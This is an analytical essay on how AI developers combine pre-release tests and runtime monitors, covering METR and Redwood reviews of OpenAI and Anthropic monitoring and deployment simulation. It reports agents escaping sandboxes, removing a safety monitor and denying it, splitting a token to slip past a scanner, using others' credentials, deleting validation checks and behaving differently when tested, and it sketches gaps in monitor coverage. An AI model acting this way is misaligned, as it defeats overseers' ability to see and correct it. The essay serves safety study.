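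In September, by contrast, nobody could have tuned the monitor to that escape in advance, and real people had to respond. The escape still resembled the July attack, since in both cases agents reached the internet from a closed environment. One detection is also weak evidence about the miss rate, because nobody knows how many other escapes there were.

In the September case, detection and the start of the review took at most 18 minutes, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. At Modgil's pace of 1.53 seconds per action, an agent could take about 5,900 more actions in that time. A developer who reported only how quickly the monitor raised an alarm, and not the time-to-response described in Google DeepMind's 2026 roadmap, would leave out most of this delay.

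OpenAI's August rules should shorten the wait before staff act. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The September timeline doesn't show whether staff met this target, because they may have paused the agent before ending the run, or OpenAI may have rated the alert as less severe. The company eventually wants the most serious alerts to shut down a run automatically. That would remove the wait, but a false alarm could then end a harmless training run.

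### What outside reviewers found at OpenAI

Nearly all of these results come from OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the main outside check. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. They had access to its internal code and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. The researchers wanted to know how much agent activity OpenAI was monitoring, and whether an agent could in principle disable or evade the monitors.

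CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from GPT-5.5 and stronger models was eligible for monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, gives a figure of 99.2% for internal Codex agents. Between May and July, a fault left about 10% of the eligible Codex traffic unread, so the monitor read only about 89% of internal Codex traffic (0.992 × 0.9). OpenAI's staff found the fault before the review and fixed it during the review.

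In March, OpenAI had reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different months and the fault may have appeared later. But they show why a developer has to count the trajectories a monitor has actually read, rather than assume that monitoring is happening because it is turned on.

A monitor can catch violations only in the traffic it reads. If violations are spread evenly over all traffic, the share it catches is its coverage multiplied by its detection rate. A monitor that detects 90% of the violations it reads would catch 68% of all violations at 75% coverage and 85% at 94% coverage. Raising the detection rate to 95% would add only about four or five percentage points, whereas raising coverage from the lower estimate of 75% to 100% would add more than 20.

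Violations may not be evenly spread, however, so a developer could monitor 99% of traffic and still miss the most dangerous 1%. In July, the most serious misbehaviour occurred in evaluations where the task was to hack, the usual safeguards were removed and no monitors checked for misbehaviour. Constantin reports that the system under review did not cover reinforcement-learning runs when the review began, but OpenAI says it was already monitoring the reasoning in many of its main training runs. The two accounts may refer to different monitors.

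The reviewers also found ways agents could have avoided monitoring that was switched on. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. Another might have let Codex agents get past security restrictions and do anything their users had permission to do. Checks on a long run could also come late, and the reviewers could not tell whether any agent had taken advantage of the delay.

An agent could in principle have used these weaknesses, and agents do sometimes interfere with monitors in practice. Constantin mentions a GPT-6 Astra agent at OpenAI that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Rein argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display agents' actions as carefully as any other critical security system, and should treat an agent's transcript as untrusted. Rein thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, and that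 recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the models' reasoning and logs. If later models leave less evidence, a replay like the July one will be a weaker guide to what a monitor can catch.

OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. Their review covered the system only as it was up to 21 July, so it is not evidence for or against OpenAI's claims about the four-layer version. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the findings were, although some secrecy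 is reasonable because a detailed list of weaknesses could help an agent or an attacker.

### Anthropic's monitoring

METR had carried out a similar exercise at Anthropic in March 2026. David Rein, who later took part in the OpenAI review, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reports that he found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report at the time. Some reduced coverage, including a fault that left part of the agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that fault within 24 hours, but Rein suspected that the system contained 5 to 20 other basic faults that agents could exploit.

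Rein concluded that if Anthropic's models were highly misaligned, its monitoring would very likely catch at least some of their attacks, probably within days or weeks. It was much less likely to catch any particular attack. For example, a monitor with an independent 20% chance of catching each attack has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but on average it would miss eight of them when they happened. That may be acceptable if the company investigates thoroughly after the first detection and can undo the effects of earlier attacks. Rein expected such an investigation to find most of the attacks, unless an agent had already tampered with the monitoring. He also warned that an undetected early attack could make later ones easier.

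Much of this confidence depended on how little the agents knew. In one test, models had to tell good ideas for evading Anthropic's controls from bad ones. The best model was right 59% of the time, little better than guessing, while a monitoring researcher got about 90% on a sample of 12 questions. Rein expected that misaligned agents with full knowledge of the system could carry out serious attacks without being caught. His results are from early March. Newer models may be better at this, so Anthropic would need to repeat the tests for each new generation.

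The findings appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a wider pilot assessment of the risks from agents that developers use internally. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes both after-the-fact monitoring and measures that block actions, such as sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes. The after-the-fact monitoring covers training, evaluations and everyday internal use. Anthropic also relies on the argument that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and lists the possibility that it has underestimated them among the report's limitations.

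In the report, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be likely to prevent catastrophic harm from internal use of a model that was misaligned only in certain situations. It considers this only "somewhat likely" for a model with a hidden misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere. One possible reason for the lower confidence is that Anthropic uses Claude models as monitors, so a fault shared by its models could affect the monitors too.

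Anthropic has had gaps in coverage besides those that METR found. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights a section of Anthropic's report about unmonitored, unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. This is another failure that better detection could not have prevented.

In October, METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment. It questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This was a much lighter check than the one in March. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions but could not test the monitors or look for activity that the company had overlooked. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted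 the review, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has announced an arrangement that would give independent evaluators more access.

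## Can better tests make monitoring unnecessary, or monitoring replace tests?

Monitors cover only part of a model's traffic, and people can be slow to act on alerts, so it is better to find failures before release. Tests miss failures because they are shorter and less varied than live use, and because models recognise them as tests. Developers are trying to make tests longer, more varied and harder to recognise.

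### Continuing real conversations

In deployment simulation, a new model continues real conversations that people had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They picked user messages at random from traffic that software had stripped of identifying details, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply.

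An automated audit searched the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model graded them for 20 known kinds, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. If 30 of 100,000 simulated replies show a problem, the forecast is that 0.03% of real replies will show it after release. The developer can check the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only disallowed content. Within that category, those tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. The simulation's forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

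The simulation did less well when compared with simply assuming that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than this assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Overall, it was no more accurate. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so the method is more useful for warning of large changes than for estimating exact rates.

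The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation software and the real product. Without them, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed the probable cause. It could measure the error only because it had live data for comparison.

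The method reduces evaluation awareness. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort records into tests and real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional type of test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious signs, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. It labeled simulated conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

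However, each simulated conversation contains only one new reply, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones. The simulation therefore will not show a model gradually going wrong by building on its own answers. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but only in preliminary experiments. Their forecasts also covered ordinary ChatGPT use, not agents that work for days.

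### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original run. Rebuilding all of these is often impractical. Running an untested model on the live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI has a second language model simulate the tools. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result. If the agent does something else, the simulator can run the command in a copy of the code from the date of the original run, look up the tool's results for similar calls, or query a read-only version of a network service.

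Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 runs by employees' coding agents. They showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools' responses, and a stronger model may detect flaws that it missed. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal a simulation, and that models are getting better at detecting these inconsistencies.

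An imperfect simulation can still be useful. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests its customer-service agents with simulated customers and tool responses. A batch of 100 trajectories takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a setup that lacked the software for reading the agent's tool calls. Leaving such faults for a monitor to find among real customers would make little sense. Nubank still tests promising versions on live traffic before it decides what to deploy, because its simulation does not reproduce what happens beyond the tools.

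### Agents that search for failures

Repeating ordinary use mostly produces ordinary behaviour, so developers can deliberately build difficult situations to find unusual failures. Anthropic tests models in high-stakes simulations with many turns, which it thinks are likely to reveal behaviour that ordinary pre-release testing would miss. It also compares results with other developers, since no single team can think of every useful scenario.

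OpenAI gives much of this work to auditor agents. An auditor changes a task or its environment, observes how the model responds, and uses the result to plan its next attempt. OpenAI's auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked them, and tried to leave a sandbox to recover lost data. They also found models that made up replacement records without telling the user.

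An auditor can also make a model suspect it is being tested, so its results need to be checked for this. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a judge from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, to score the model's awareness of the test on a scale up to 10. A model gets a 10 if it explains, without a hint from the auditor, how it knows it is in a safety test. If the auditor rewinds a conversation to try something else, the judge still counts remarks from the discarded version, since the model may remain suspicious without mentioning it again.

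Auditors look for the worst behaviour they can find, so the number of failures they find is not an estimate of how often those failures will occur. A failure that took an auditor 10,000 attempts to produce might never happen in live use, or it might happen every day.

### Forecasting what tests are too small to show

A million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe if a tester asks it once, but could cause a failure if many users ask it.

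The team found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the probability keeps rising tenfold each time the set becomes ten times as large, the riskiest of a million queries would have a probability of about 1 in 10. The tester would have good reason to expect a failure at that scale without having seen one.

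The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the team had tested. With 3,000 test queries, a developer could forecast for about 3 million, but a popular model may receive billions. A trend measured in one mix of queries is also a poor guide to a different mix. If none of the test queries involves a new tool, the forecast won't include the failures that the tool makes possible.

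A forecast also doesn't show what the failure would look like. The simplest way to get examples is to generate transcripts until the behaviour appears, but a behaviour with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing takes an average of 100,000 transcripts per example. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares more efficient methods, which build a model to produce realistic examples. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline that collects genuine examples through this repeated generation and then trains the model on them. The baseline needs some genuine examples, so it offers little help with a failure that nobody has produced.

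### When a test and real use disagree

In a December 2026 account, OpenAI describes fixed tests, observation of live use and auditor agents as complementary, with none sufficient alone. One reason is the surprising finding that models that did a lot of "metagaming" respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Metagaming is OpenAI's word for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or overseen, rather than about the task itself. OpenAI has found that it increased over parts of the training of o3 and later models.

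Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study behind this finding, which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November. They compared how six models did in a test called "Respecting Warnings" and in similar situations from de-identified records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

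In the test, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases. Their success seems to have depended mainly on what they thought the test was measuring. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

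Hsu and Arnesen caution that six models are a small sample and that they could match test cases with real ones only roughly. Some of the gap may therefore reflect harder test cases. But other work also suggests that a model's guess about the purpose of a test affects how it behaves. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance with potentially harmful requests to whether a model treats the request as a test of its capabilities.

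Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research studied covert actions, such as lying or withholding information. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, models acted covertly more often when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from their reasoning, and less often when they added such thoughts. A developer therefore cannot correct for awareness by adjusting every test score in the same direction.

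Even so, models that scored higher on the test of warnings tended to do better in real use, so a developer could use the test to choose between two models. To learn how often either would ignore a warning in practice, the developer would need records of live use. The same problem appears in those records, where the models wrote that they were being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

### What only a test can do

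A monitor collects evidence only once the model is running, which may be too late if the first failure is irreversible, such as a leak of medical records.

Monitoring also covers only the situations that arise in use. Six months of clean records from an office agent are little evidence of how the same model would behave in a hospital. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its own monitoring, where the situations reflect how its researchers work. It adds that when a monitor blocks an action, the company can't learn what the model would have done next. In a test, the developer can choose the situation, turn off the safeguards and repeat the run many times.

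Developers can repeat tests to look for the causes of an agent's behavior. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases from October in which agents at OpenAI disabled monitoring during ordinary engineering work. One was the Astra agent that denied having removed a safety monitor. OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade this type of monitoring in particular. To find out, it plans to run paired tests and to rerun the agents from the same point in the task. For example, the component in the agent's way could be a misalignment monitor in one version of a paired test and an ordinary logging tool in the other. If agents removed both equally often, evasion would be a less likely explanation.

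A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot monitor people who run it on their own computers. A company that runs the model may add a monitor, but someone who wants to misuse the model can leave the monitor out. The developer also can't withdraw the copies, so it can influence the model's behaviour only before publication.

### How an incident becomes a test

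Incidents in live use can lead to better tests, as they did with OpenAI's long-running model. OpenAI argues that a test is most useful when it matches both the mix and the length of real runs, and incidents provide direct examples of both. OpenAI also confirms failures found by auditor agents, then uses them to build fixed tests that it can give to every later model.

It is hard to decide how general a test based on an incident should be. In one of the October cases, a researcher asked an agent to collect employee feedback from Slack without posting anything there. The agents working on the task eventually applied this rule to safety alerts and emptied the lists of people who should receive them. In the other case, an agent copying part of a software system passed the job on with a looser version of the monitoring requirement, which both agents involved took as permission to drop the monitor.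 People stopped seeing the monitor's findings in both cases, but a test that repeated the Slack request would have been poor preparation for the second.

A broader test could vary the instruction, the tool and the type of monitor, but it would still cover only variations on failures someone had already noticed.

Training on the incidents adds another problem, because a model can learn to pass the test without learning the rule behind it. In the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training against covert actions reduced them from 13.0% to 0.4% of cases for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. It also made the models write more explicitly that they might be in a test. Since such thoughts by themselves reduced covert actions, part of the improvement may disappear in real use. A developer can get better evidence by keeping some incidents out of training, for example by training on six of ten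 incidents with similar causes and testing on the other four. Even a good result would apply only to failures like those ten.

Developers can misjudge how often a failure will occur even when they already know about it. OpenAI had seen calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 and was tracking it by name, but still underestimated its rate in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. Developers therefore have to keep checking a test against live use even after they add a known incident to it.

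### Do the two layers multiply?

The share of failure types that get past both tests and a monitor is the share that the tests miss multiplied by the share of those that the monitor also misses. People often argue for using both by multiplying their overall miss rates, so if each misses 10%, only 1% should get past both. This is correct if the monitor is no worse at catching the failures that the tests missed than at catching the others, but its miss rate on those failures may be much higher than its overall rate.

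Suppose there are 1,000 failure types, and the monitor misses half of those that the tests miss.

| | Monitor catches | Monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests catch | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Tests miss | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each layer still misses 10% of failure types, but 5% now get past both, five times as many as if the misses were independent. In the worst case, the two layers miss the same types, and the monitor catches nothing that the tests missed.

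Developers could easily overlook this, because they mostly evaluate a monitor on failures they already know about. In the table, the monitor misses only 50 of the 900 types that the tests catch, or 5.6%. Multiplying that by the tests' miss rate of 10% suggests that both miss about 0.6% of types, a ninth of the true figure.

How often monitors miss the same failures as tests depends on why the tests missed them. If a failure was too rare to appear in a few thousand test runs, a monitor has a good chance of recognising it when it occurs. Monitors also have a good chance of recognising many failures that need a long run to develop. In the replay of the long-running model's misbehaviour, for example, the new safeguards missed only low-severity actions.

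The overlap is likely to be much larger for failures nobody has thought of. A test author who never imagined that an agent would read "don't post messages" as a ban on safety alerts probably won't have told the monitor to look for it. A general instruction to look for anything suspicious helps, but less reliably than a specific one. The audit by Williams and colleagues would have found calculator hacking without a specific instruction, which is encouraging, but that is only one behaviour, and a relatively common one.

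A model that hides its abilities or intent could defeat both tests and monitoring. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic warns that models may understand their tests and monitoring better than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model could deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities to reduce later monitoring. Graders and monitors also depend on some of the same evidence. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deceptive behaviour often requires a model's written reasoning to reveal its intent. A model that stopped revealing its intent there would weaken both the tests and the monitor.

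The best way to measure the overlap is to run the monitor on failures that the ordinary tests missed. Auditor agents provide such failures, and OpenAI uses them to check whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour. If an auditor finds 40 failures that the fixed tests missed and the monitor misses 10 of them, b is about 25%. The true figure could be higher, because an auditor and a monitor built from similar models may miss the same failures.

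Outside reviewers have started to assess these layers separately. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims about attempts by models to subvert their safeguards. The claims are that training did not encourage such attempts, that strong tests do not bring them out, that none occurred in internal use, and that the reasoning behind one would be detectable. The evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence that no attempt occurred if the reasoning behind one would not be detectable.

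### How far a developer should rely on monitoring

OpenAI defends limited, monitored use as a way to learn what tests cannot show. The main example is its long-running model, whose problems OpenAI might have discovered only after a wider release if it had not limited use first.

But a model with limited access can still harm people who don't have access to it. The model's contest entry and the attack on Hugging Face both affected outsiders. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this with an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't on board. However, the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so more testing before internal use would not have avoided the risk. A test that gives an agent real tools and a possible route to the internet needs a monitor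 too.

Zvi Mowshowitz supports monitoring as one defence among several, though he objected in thezvi that OpenAI had left the cause of the misbehaviour in place. He thinks gradual release can work if a developer uses it to find the underlying problem. If the developer only fixes each new symptom, he expects later models to get better at escaping until the monitors fail. He argues that an employer would dismiss an employee who kept trying to get around its security. He also notes that OpenAI learned of some escapes because the model openly reported them, which a more strategic model would not do.

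OpenAI's best reply is that it changed the model as well as the monitor, and that training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned through longer runs. Mowshowitz accepts that this may have helped but doubts that forgetting was the main cause. When a scanner found a login token and blocked the model, the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together later. It wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner. This supports Mowshowitz, because the model had not forgotten the scanner. Comparing how often the model tries to break its restrictions before and after the training would give better evidence, because a fall in successful attempts could be due to the monitor alone.

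After the Hugging Face attack, Mowshowitz argued in thezvi that a model has already failed when it tries to attack a target it should know is real, whether or not it succeeds. This is a good standard for judging the model, but the target's owners also care whether the attack succeeds. He also suggested that a developer might have to treat the training run that produced such a model as a failure and start again. That would address the cause more directly, but he concedes that it currently looks like an unreasonably high bar.

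Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, prefers network logs and access limits to AI monitors. A rule that blocks every outside address except those on a list works the same way every time, no matter what an agent writes. The events of July partly support this view, since OpenAI's first effective alert came from a security system that detected unusual use of login credentials.

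Access limits have gaps too, and the long-running model found one in its sandbox after an hour of searching. They also do little about an agent that misuses access it needs. In the salary file example, the agent had permission to email the suppliers, so the network log would show an ordinary email to an approved address. It therefore makes sense to remove any access an agent doesn't need, and to monitor the actions it must be free to take. OpenAI's newest system combines the two by comparing transcripts with network logs.

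Monitoring could also give developers an excuse to release models earlier. A company under pressure from competitors may be more willing to accept a doubtful test result if it can promise to watch the model closely. But monitoring has also slowed OpenAI down, which is the best evidence against this concern. The company withdrew its long-running model from its own staff, even though they were using it to speed up their work, and it uses alerts during training to help decide whether to pause a run.

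Whether an early release is reasonable depends partly on how often the monitor catches failures that the tests miss. A company can estimate this by running the monitor on such failures before setting the release date.
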